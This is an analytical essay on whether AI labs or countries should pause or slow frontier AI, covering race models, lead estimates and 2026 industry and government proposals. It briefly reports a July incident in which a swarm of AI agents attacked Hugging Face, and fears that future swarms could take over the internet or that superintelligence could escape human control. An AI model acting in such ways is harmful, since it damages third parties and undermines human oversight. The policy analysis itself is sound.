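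Tan doubts that voluntary pause agreements can work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged, and prefers to change what the winner gets. If the loser were guaranteed a large enough share of the prize, neither side would need to hurry. In the example with a loss of 20, the loser would have to receive about 44 per cent of the prize for the two countries to wait as long as a planner acting for both would want. Tan also suggests requiring a developer to deposit money in advance, which it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate.

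### What happens when one side slows first

The models so far allow only one decision, but a real company can slow down, see what its rival does, and speed up again. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse a race between two firms that can each change speed at any time. In their model, the firms care only about profit, and safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. A disaster is possible only if the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

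If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, constant racing by both is no longer stable, but it is stable for both to keep pace with safety knowledge. At intermediate levels, both patterns are stable, so what each firm does depends on what it expects the other to do.

Fudenberg and Koh analyze an intermediate case in which a firm with a small lead slows to the pace of safety research while its rival races to catch up. If the rival slows once the two are level, both remain safe permanently, and the leader was right to slow first. If the rival never slows, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The difference is only 1.5 per cent, but a firm interested solely in profit would refuse to slow. At a higher level of danger, slowing for a while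 is more profitable than racing from the start, even against a rival that always races.

This is the best formal support for Geoffrey Irving's plan, in which a laboratory stops first and resumes if the others do not follow. Stopping first can start a lasting slowdown if the rival reciprocates, and the leader can limit its losses by resuming if the rival does not. But the 1.5 per cent comes from numbers the two economists chose to illustrate the theory. A real company could lose far more, particularly if customers who left did not come back.

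Secrecy makes cooperation harder. If a firm's rival can see its model only at release, the firm can race unnoticed before then and build a lead that it keeps even after the rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, mutual restraint survives only if the delay before the rival sees the model is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay. Information increases danger in the 2013 model, but it reduces danger in theirs because firms can respond to what they learn by slowing down together or by punishing a firm that speeds up.

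### How long the leads are

None of these papers measures a real lead, although how much is lost by stopping depends heavily on its size. Tan assumes the countries are level, and the other papers let the lead take any value.

The most useful estimate concerns the United States and China. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its follower, and uses six months for most calculations. The range comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed a plan for the United States and China to pause together. Both this range and MIRI's similar estimate of about six months are judgements, not measurements.

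The leading American laboratory has a shorter lead over its nearest competitor than over the best Chinese company, as long as that competitor is also American and ahead of the Chinese company. By the AI Futures Project's figures, the lead over the nearest competitor would then be at most eight months, and it could easily be a few weeks. A laboratory that pauses should therefore expect an American rival to pass it well before a Chinese one does.

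The lead of closed models over open-weight ones also limits how long a pause is effective. Once a developer publishes the weights of a model as capable as the one a paused laboratory is withholding, anybody with enough chips can run the published model and train it further, so the pause prevents much less harm. None of the models of the race estimates this lead in months.

Public test results for released models are also a poor guide to how long a company could stop without falling behind. A company may have a much better model in internal use than the one it sells, and it may release a new model early because a competitor has just released one.

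### From months to capability

One way to convert time into capability is to measure how long the tasks that models can complete would take a skilled person. If that length doubles every four months, a rival that continues at this pace while a laboratory pauses will handle tasks about 27 per cent longer after six weeks and 2.8 times as long after six months.

Suppose the leader's models can complete tasks that take a person 20 hours, while its rival is six months behind, with models that can complete tasks of about seven hours. If the leader pauses for six weeks, the rival reaches nine hours and is still more than four and a half months behind. If the leader pauses for six months, the two are level when the leader resumes.

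This conversion assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on what the leader does. Gan assumes instead that a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. Learning closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so the follower gains less from it as it gets closer to a leader that has stopped. In the simplest version, the time to catch up is ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where δ is that monthly share and u is the follower's speed of learning from the leader divided by the speed of its own research when the leader stops. With a six-month lead and a u of about 3.9, catching up takes 12 months, twice the lead.

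The table uses this simple version to show how much of a six-month lead would remain.

| Length of the leader's pause | Growth in the rival's task length at a steady speed | Lead left if the rival keeps its speed | Lead left if the rival also learns less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.27 times | 77% | 79% |
| Three months | 1.7 times | 50% | 59% |
| Six months | 2.8 times | None | 31% |
| Twelve months | 8 times | Overtaken six months earlier | None |

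A follower's dependence on the leader therefore makes almost no difference in a pause of a few weeks, because the follower still has plenty to learn, but it makes a large difference in a pause of six months or more. Supporters of a short unilateral pause don't need to argue that it would slow everyone, and that argument wouldn't help them much.

The figures for longer pauses overstate how much ground the leader loses in one respect, because a leader that has kept buying chips can use the compute overhang to recover some of it afterwards. They also understate the loss, because AI systems increasingly help with AI research and a follower may speed up as its own models improve.

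### How much followers depend on the leader

In the version of Gan's model that lets research speed up over time, learning from the leader accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements, then worked out how much learning would make them consistent. With the same catch-up time, the simple version of the model gives 94 per cent for a four-month lead and 58 per cent for an eight-month one. The calculation shows how much learning the assumed lead and catch-up time imply, not how much Chinese laboratories or other followers actually learn from the leader.

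If the follower relied entirely on its own research and kept its present speed, it would catch up in six months. If it also had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. The time a leading country can safely stop could thus vary by a factor of nearly three, depending on something nobody has measured.

Followers can learn from a leader by reading its papers, studying how its products behave, training their own models on its models' answers, and hiring people who have worked for it. They also see which approaches succeeded, which saves them from trying the others.

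How much a pause cuts off these sources depends heavily on what the laboratory stops doing. A laboratory that postpones one large training run but keeps publishing and selling its existing models still gives followers most of what they had before, without adding new discoveries. Stopping all capabilities research would slow followers more, though they could still learn from the laboratory's earlier work.

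*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that spies can also erode much of the leader's advantage through operations less ambitious than stealing a model's weights. If secrets leak easily, racing produces a less durable lead, so a pause gives up less than it seems to. But a country that pauses without improving its security lets spies keep closing the gap.

Gan estimates that using better security to halve the rate at which a follower learns from the leader would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as restrictions on chip exports might, would lengthen it to 13.5 months. A leader that wanted to stop for longer could therefore start by protecting its research. The model doesn't include the cost of doing so, or the damage to safety research if laboratories publish less.

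Holly Elmore's argument that rivals would have nothing new to imitate is also much stronger for a national pause than for a pause at one company. Foreign developers would lose their main source of new ideas if the whole American frontier stopped, but if only one American laboratory stopped, they could still learn from its competitors, and those competitors could still learn from one another.

### A laboratory's pause

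A laboratory can stop training without closing its business. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) divides a laboratory's computing power between serving customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory at full speed uses 50 per cent for capabilities, 5 per cent for safety and 45 per cent for customers. If it stopped capabilities research, it could roughly double the computing power for customers or increase the computing power for safety elevenfold. A company short of chips might earn more for a few months.

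The losses come later, when a competitor releases a better model. Customers who can easily switch suppliers may leave, and some will not return. Researchers who want to build the most capable systems may move to a rival and take what they know with them. Investors who valued the company on its expected growth may offer worse terms, which would limit the chips it could buy after the pause. Doubling the length of the pause would probably more than double these losses. Customers expect gaps between models, so they may barely notice a six-week delay. Anthropic presumably hoped for this when it postponed its next flagship model by six weeks. But a year without a new model could push a company out of the leading group.

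A company outside that group may also have less influence over standards and laws. Laboratories often give this as a reason to stay at the frontier, and the argument has some merit because governments do consult the companies that build the most capable systems. But it could justify any training run, and racing to keep influence is only worthwhile if the company eventually uses it.

A pause by one company may also remove little danger. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies that share the risk of catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize. In the model, racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates the engineering side of AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common limit chosen to benefit all three, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to about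 4 per cent. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, the others also slow somewhat, but the industry gets only part of the benefit.

The 75 per cent is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, not a forecast. The comparison is more informative than the absolute figures. It also contradicts the idea that rivals will inevitably speed up when someone stops, though Gan warns that their response depends on how the prize is divided and may not always reinforce restraint.

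### A country's pause

A national pause stops every laboratory in the country at once, so none loses customers or staff to a domestic competitor, which is much of the harm a company risks by pausing alone. But a national pause puts the country's whole lead at risk. If only one American company paused, the country would keep almost all of its lead as long as another American company was close behind.

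| | One laboratory stops | One country stops |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest competitor | Probably another company in the same country | The leading foreign company |
| Time before it is overtaken | The lead over the next laboratory, perhaps weeks | About 4–8 months, or 12 if followers depend heavily on the leader |
| Who bears the cost | Its customers, staff and investors | The whole domestic industry, and possibly national security |
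| Effect on followers | Small, because they can learn from other laboratories | Larger, because the main source of new ideas stops |
| Ways to protect the lead | Securing its own models and research | Security rules for every laboratory, export controls and diplomacy |
| How it ends | A decision by the company | A change in law or policy |

The most serious risk of stopping alone is to national security. If advanced AI gives its owner a decisive military advantage, a country that falls behind could lose its independence, which would be worse than any commercial loss. Falling behind for a few months may not matter much if the advantage is modest or rivals can copy it quickly. Roussel and colleagues find that pausing becomes easier to justify as the winner's advantage shrinks. Nobody knows how large that advantage would be, and people who expect superintelligence to arrive suddenly have the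 most reason to fear both the AI and the country that owns it.

Companies might also relocate. A firm can move its headquarters and some of its staff quickly, but it would also need chips, electricity and a government willing to host it. The expense would hardly be justified for a pause of a few months, but it might be for an indefinite ban, especially if another government offered money and data centres. If the law did not cover foreign subsidiaries, a firm that had them would not even have to move. If the host were an ally, the move would do less harm to the pausing country's security but would still defeat the purpose of the pause.

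Gan estimates how a country's pause would affect the danger to everyone. If both countries race at full speed, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 per cent. It falls to 29 per cent if the leader alone stops for 12 months while continuing its safety research, and to 27 per cent if both stop for 12 months. On these figures, a leader at least a year ahead reduces the danger almost as much by stopping alone for a year as it would through a mutual pause of the same length. A mutual pause is more valuable because it can last longer, and one of 24 months lowers the chance to 7 per cent.

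These results assume that the danger ends as soon as one country builds AI better than any human scientist, perhaps because that country then protects everyone. In the model, the leader uses its pause to learn how to build such AI safely and still builds it first. If the follower instead goes on to build its own dangerous system, the chance of a catastrophe is 79 per cent even with a 24-month mutual pause. Anyone who doubts, as Bensinger does, that a careful winner could stop the others has little reason to be reassured by the 29 per cent figure.

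How a country slows down also matters. One policy Gan tests caps monthly risk and lets development go only as fast as the cap allows. It lowers the danger from the leader's own systems, but raises the chance of a catastrophe somewhere from 80 to 97 per cent. The cap slows the leader late, when systems are most capable, which lets a reckless follower catch up at the most dangerous point. Fixing research at 5 per cent of computing power and safety at 25 per cent throughout lowers the chance of a catastrophe to 41 per cent. A country slowing alone has a reason to act early, while it can still stay ahead of the follower. Some people in the 2023 forum debate wanted instead to save a pause until just before AI became dangerous.

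## June to December 2026: calls from inside the laboratories for a coordinated slowdown

The models of the race suggest that a laboratory that slows down alone falls behind and removes only part of the danger. In the summer of 2026, people inside the laboratories began to describe their position in much the same way, and to ask governments and each other for a slowdown that everyone would join. Campaigners had wanted this since March 2023, but the new requests came from people building the AI systems, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who had both declined to sign the 2023 letter.

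### Anthropic's conditional offer

Anthropic published the first of these requests, *When AI builds itself*, on 4 June. The company reported that it was handing a growing share of its AI development to AI systems, and that with enough computing power this could lead to recursive self-improvement. It added that this had not happened yet and was not inevitable.

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Anthropic's view that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". In a longer extract posted by the blogger skybrian, Anthropic offers to help develop ways for laboratories to check that others around the world have really slowed down and that nobody is secretly using the slowdown to get ahead. The company expects that, if such checks existed, it would slow down or pause, provided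 that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

This conditional commitment closely resembles the one Michaël Trazzi had demanded from DeepMind during his hunger strike nine months earlier. It is cautious, since Anthropic wrote that it "expects" to slow down and the checks did not yet exist. But it partly replaced the promise to pause whatever its rivals did, which Anthropic had dropped in February. The company's reasoning had not changed. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Warning*, it thought a pause by one company would have little effect if other well-funded laboratories continued, and that a useful slowdown would need clear rules for when it started and ended.

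Some coverage overstated the offer. According to the headline of *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026), the company urged a global pause, but it had asked only for the means to arrange one.

### The employees' letter

The employees' letter of 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", also asked for the means to slow down. It said that every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, and that nobody had the tools to control the pace of the whole frontier. Its only request was for the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. It did not say that anyone should slow down yet.

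The list of signatories grew quickly. akrolsmir (2026) copied it in *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. The programmer Simon Willison later reported a total of 1,324. Among the signatories, Fortune (2026) highlighted Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

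*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who searched the list for each employer on the first evening and took each workforce's size from LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

About 4 per cent of the three workforces had therefore signed within a day. The rest may have disagreed, had no time to read the letter, or worked in jobs unrelated to training models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who published the count, thought that a much larger share of the best-known researchers had signed. Many Meta employees signed, but he noted that SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's laboratory xAI, was conspicuously missing.

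The Decoder pointed out that the signatories did not all want the same thing. In comments that Mowshowitz reprinted, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Micah Carroll thought that people might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, thought coordination was necessary for survival "since no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

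Mowshowitz thought the wording made this breadth possible. The letter separates preparing for a slowdown from starting one, uses "pacing" instead of "pause", and doesn't spell out how bad the danger might be. Nate Soares of MIRI disliked that last omission. He called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but still "softpedaling". He wrote that experts disagreed about whether AI had a 2 to 20 per cent or an above 90 per cent chance of destroying civilisation, and that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. He also thought the letter's "security measures" and "oversight" would be useless against a machine already improving itself, but he welcomed the admission that society might need to buy time.

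OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI expected that the world might have to pace AI "at some point in the future", and the day after the letter appeared, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The letter did not address models whose weights anyone can download, and such models can undo much of what a slowdown gains. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* noted that the same laboratories had championed openness in another letter only days before. Anthropic had not signed that earlier letter.

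Two further appeals came in early September. The New York State Assembly (2026) published a statement by the lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety. The lawmakers thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They addressed their appeal to the laboratories, whereas the employees had addressed theirs to the government.

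Pachocki went further than either. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he recalled a night in mid-2023 when early results on reasoning models convinced him that he would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in his lifetime. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* quotes his conclusion that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared standards. This comes close to endorsing unilateral slowdowns, since a laboratory can slow down voluntarily before any agreement exists. OpenAI had released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, three days earlier.

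### Why Amodei wanted to slow down in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) explained why he now wanted slower progress. He had seen little sense in it in 2023 because he doubted that anyone could make good use of the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so working on their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 could do all these things, and he called them an almost endless "gold mine" for alignment research. He thought that spending even one or two extra years on that research before models reached critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risk.

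Two things had persuaded him. One was the pace of AI progress, which he wrote had been drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was the July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

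His argument resembles that of people in the 2023 forum debate who wanted to delay a pause until researchers had better models to study. It is reasonable for alignment research, though the comparison with bacteria is probably too harsh, since some alignment researchers were already fully occupied studying GPT-4 in 2023. But the March 2023 letter also asked for time to set up auditors, regulators and a system for tracking computing power. None of that required a more capable model, and Amodei's own 2026 plan depended on similar institutions, which still barely existed.

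Amodei's plan has three steps, which he did not think had to happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would admit a team of outside evaluators, such as staff from the non-profit METR, and give them ongoing access like that of employees. They would check that the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished product. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

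In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic took only the first step unilaterally. That step doesn't slow anything down, but it would let others see whether a company was keeping a later promise to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh had suggested evaluators inside the companies for the same reason. Amodei also stressed that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. In his view, a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead.

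### Export controls and cooperation with China

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei thought democracies could slow down without China only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. He expected that a Chinese laboratory, if it were ahead, would take alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent. He also feared that even if the laboratory avoided a disaster, China could use AI, for example in drones, to dominate democracies militarily.

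On this view, the lead gives democracies time to work on safety, so Amodei also wanted to enlarge it. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he asked the government not to sell China advanced AI chips, to crack down on smuggling, and to prevent unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of someone else's model. Anthropic has argued separately that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid wasting it.

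Export controls and a slowdown among democracies support each other. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and halve their speed, while Chinese developers continue at their old speed and learn nothing from them. The lead then lasts a year. If export controls had first extended the lead to nine months, the same slowdown could last eighteen months.

Combining export controls with an agreement that includes China is harder, and how much harder depends on the agreement. A hotline for reporting accidents doesn't change who is ahead, so two rivals can set one up while restricting trade. Western countries limited technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and still negotiated arms treaties with it. China would find a shared limit on the speed of AI development much harder to accept, because it would keep China behind for as long as it lasted. In *How to Make an AI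 Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never agree to be permanently second, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal.

In Salib's approach, the threat is useful because the United States can hold back if China agrees to a deal. In November, Amodei still wanted to negotiate with China "while also holding the line on export controls". If he means that the controls should stay whatever China agrees to, the United States could not offer to lift them, which is one of the best offers it could make. Controls therefore conflict with cooperation only when an agreement requires real sacrifice from China, as a global pause or speed limit would.

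It is also unclear how much time the controls gain in practice. Chinese companies rent advanced American chips remotely from data centres in South-East Asia, and NDTV reports that Beijing has avoided buying some permitted Nvidia chips to develop its own industry. Chips made in China would be harder for foreign inspectors to count under any later treaty. China can also retaliate by restricting the rare earths that American manufacturers need.

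Stefan Bauschard, a writer on education and AI, accepted that the United States could not stop while China continued, but thought Amodei had not shown why a lead in AI would be decisive. A country might have the best model and still lack the factories, energy and engineers to turn it into military power. An overwhelming American lead might also frighten China into acting, for example against Taiwan, before it was too late. Bauschard also saw a contradiction in fearing that advanced AI would escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese government. This last objection is only partly fair, because Amodei had treated China losing control of its AI and China using AI to dominate militarily as separate dangers. The risk of provoking China is a more serious objection, and that risk grows with the size of the lead Amodei wants.

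### How rivals and governments responded

Altman replied on the day the essay appeared that "we need to pace the frontier", and supported letting independent evaluators into the companies, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis had already proposed his American standards body in July. Mark Zuckerberg was the exception among the heads of the big laboratories. ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns.

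Altman and Musk endorsed the direction but not a specific limit, which would have committed them to more. Zuckerberg's position lets each company decide when to wait, so it depends on every company being as careful as Meta believes itself to be.

President Trump rejected the idea two days after the essay. In a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*, he wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. He described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He and Amodei agreed that the United States must stay ahead of China, but Trump concluded from this that it should not slow down. He was also more willing than Amodei to sell China chips, including Nvidia's H200, and his administration had so far refrained from punishing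 Chinese companies for distillation.

Chinese officials objected to the other half of Amodei's plan, which was to curb China's AI development. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for countries to work together. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions to contain China. Only days earlier, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of malicious distillation, an accusation China's commerce ministry called groundless.

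As KPBS describes them, the two Chinese replies neither rejected a slowdown in itself nor offered one. Together with Trump's post, they show that the plan was open to political attack in both countries, in Washington as a proposal to slow down and in Beijing as a proposal to hold China back.

The two governments nevertheless agreed on a small first step when Xi Jinping visited the White House later that month. They announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, and further talks. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged them to discuss pacing at the meeting, starting with a shared definition of urgent safety concerns and some exchange of research. Axios reported that the Americans called the talks a "super intelligence" dialogue, while the Chinese statement, according to The Express Tribune, called them the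 "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both countries remained free to develop AI as fast as they liked. But the hotline could matter later, because if each government reports accidents quickly and honestly, the other has more reason to trust a more demanding agreement.

In the United States, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Amodei later noted that it recommended industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so it did not provide the legal limits his second step needed.

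### The obstacle in competition law

Companies in the United States face legal risk if they agree with each other to build better models more slowly. The Sherman Act, the country's main competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering such an arrangement, warns that opponents could describe one as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Agreements of that kind normally hurt customers, who wait longer for better products and may pay more for existing ones.

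A worried laboratory can slow down on its own without breaking competition law, but its leaders think that this helps careless rivals. If it tries to get its rivals to promise to slow down too, it risks prosecution and private lawsuits. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust as an obstacle when he signed the July letter, and Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support".

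Holland & Knight found that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives only partial protection. Congress designed the law for companies that research or make something together, so it fits a joint project on alignment better than a promise to postpone a training run. The firm therefore recommends involving the government and suggests that Congress might create a safe harbour, an exemption for agreements that meet stated conditions.

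A badly drafted antitrust exemption could protect a cartel. Companies could use it to delay cheaper models, share commercial secrets or force out a new competitor while claiming to act for safety. Congress could reduce the danger by exempting only specific limits on frontier training, having an agency supervise them, and making the exemption expire unless legislators renewed it. Even then, the companies would have to worry about their duties to shareholders, contracts with customers and competition authorities in other countries.

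Congress could also avoid most of the problem by setting the limit itself, because a company that slows down to comply with a statute has made no agreement with its rivals. By November, Amodei was asking for legislation.

### Pachocki's common limit

In mid-November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued against gradually handing control to AI systems. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* quotes Altman as saying it would be "very bad" if companies treated the next four years like the last four. He wanted shared safety standards because the companies did not know enough about how their rivals worked.

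On 22 November, Pachocki proposed what such a standard could measure. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, developers would promise not to cross a common limit on capability until their "ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour" reached a definite milestone. Altman called Pachocki's essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

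The limit would rely partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and researchers often report its logarithm. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities were about 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki thought new abilities might emerge between 0.68 and 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but he didn't know what they would be and wasn't proposing that range as the limit.

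A limit on perplexity would not loosen as algorithms improve, unlike the limits on computation that PauseAI and MIRI both propose. But post-training can make a model far more capable without changing its earlier perplexity score. Laboratories also use different data, so their scores are comparable only if somebody tests every model on the same text. Under a binding limit, a developer would have a reason to make its model look worse on that text. Pachocki accepted that the industry would have to combine perplexity with other measures.

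He gave one example of a milestone, a successor to the systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that he didn't specify the milestone itself, how to measure it or who would check it. These are serious gaps, because a limit without agreed conditions for lifting it could become an indefinite ban or be abandoned the first time a company wanted to exceed it.

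Pachocki and Amodei disagreed about how much AI was already speeding up its own development. Amodei thought that AI's growing role in building AI was the main cause of the faster progress since the summer. Pachocki attributed the acceleration at OpenAI in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. He expected AI to help find fundamental improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027. If Pachocki is right, the laboratories had slightly longer to agree on a limit than Amodei's account suggests.

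### Amodei's five principles, and why he still opposed a pause

On 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders each published new proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined an American law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators, and it took first steps towards adopting the others voluntarily.

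A speed limit on self-improvement could be a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build the next one. Suppose the first new model takes six months to build and each model halves the time needed for its successor. Without a limit, the next three would take three months, six weeks and three weeks, so the fourth model would be ready after about 11 months. If the law required a wait of 60 to 90 days after each model, and work on the successor began only then, the fourth would take about 17 to 20 months. More importantly, the gap between models could never shrink below two or three months, however good the models became. The real delay would be shorter, because staff and older models could start on the successor during the wait. Inspectors would also have to find out which model had done which work, and they would probably need the embedded evaluators to do so.

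Amodei wanted the federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed, and he didn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with him on both. Mowshowitz also reported that Amodei supported three bills to tighten controls on chips and thought the United States was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

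Even so, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believed that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI would bring great benefits, and that developers could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that developers could not build AI safely.

Amodei's first reason is an objection to a unilateral pause by democracies. It does not apply to a pause that China verifiably joins, the kind Anthropic said in June it would probably take part in. The other two reasons apply to any long pause, though a short one would only postpone the benefits. Someone less sure that developers can build AI safely will give the third reason little weight. The June statement and Amodei's essay are compatible if Anthropic wants a pause available for emergencies and a slower pace until then, but the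 June statement was more favorable to a pause.

A slowdown is also probably not much more feasible than a pause. Both need verification, a way to deal with competition law and some understanding with China. A slowdown may even be harder to verify, because it is easier for inspectors to tell whether a data centre is training a large model than whether a company is improving its models at two-thirds of its former speed. The advantage of a slowdown is that companies and governments would have to give up less, so more of them might agree to it.

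### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed a limit on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises their two principles. Under the first, the industry would set a limit that could rise as safety measures improved and people became more capable. Under the second, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The requirements for the first threshold would focus on whether people could still monitor the models.

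Their reason for the first principle was that they thought even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control if it were vastly smarter than people, so solving alignment would not be enough to justify unlimited progress. It is unusual for a company to give a reason that doesn't depend on AI having the wrong goals. Altman expected that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it was comfortable letting AI become.

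The proposal would permit some superintelligence but limit how far it went, so it is looser than the prohibition in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Altman had not signed a year earlier. OpenAI wrote that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered human control, and that every laboratory should be willing to promise this. Altman admitted that the proposal was a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. The proposal leaves out how to compare a machine with people when it may be far better than them at mathematics and worse at other things.

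OpenAI also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards. In September it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at a "real competitive cost", and it now decided to publish its perplexity scores despite their commercial value. Publishing them is a small unilateral step that makes a shared limit easier to negotiate. But rivals also learn from the scores how far ahead or behind they are, and in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, this knowledge makes them less careful unless they can also reach an agreement.

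By then a federal law had become somewhat more likely. Democrats had made large gains in November's midterm elections, and some lawmakers were discussing a Senate committee to coordinate AI policy, though Trump still opposed broad restrictions.

### Too weak or too convenient

Mowshowitz welcomed many of the November principles but not the strategy behind them. Amodei has long called that strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that careful development can succeed commercially and other companies copy it. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic was racing to superintelligence in order to run the race to the top, and was encouraging its rivals to do both. He considered Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate", so he didn't think getting rivals to match it would justify the extra speed. Amodei conceded that being ahead accelerates the field, and that a company can still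 influence others from second place.

People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone raise the more basic objection that delaying it by two years is useful only if those years produce a way to control it or a decision to stop. Amodei's case for pacing assumes that alignment research will succeed with somewhat more time, while MIRI's researchers think it may need decades.

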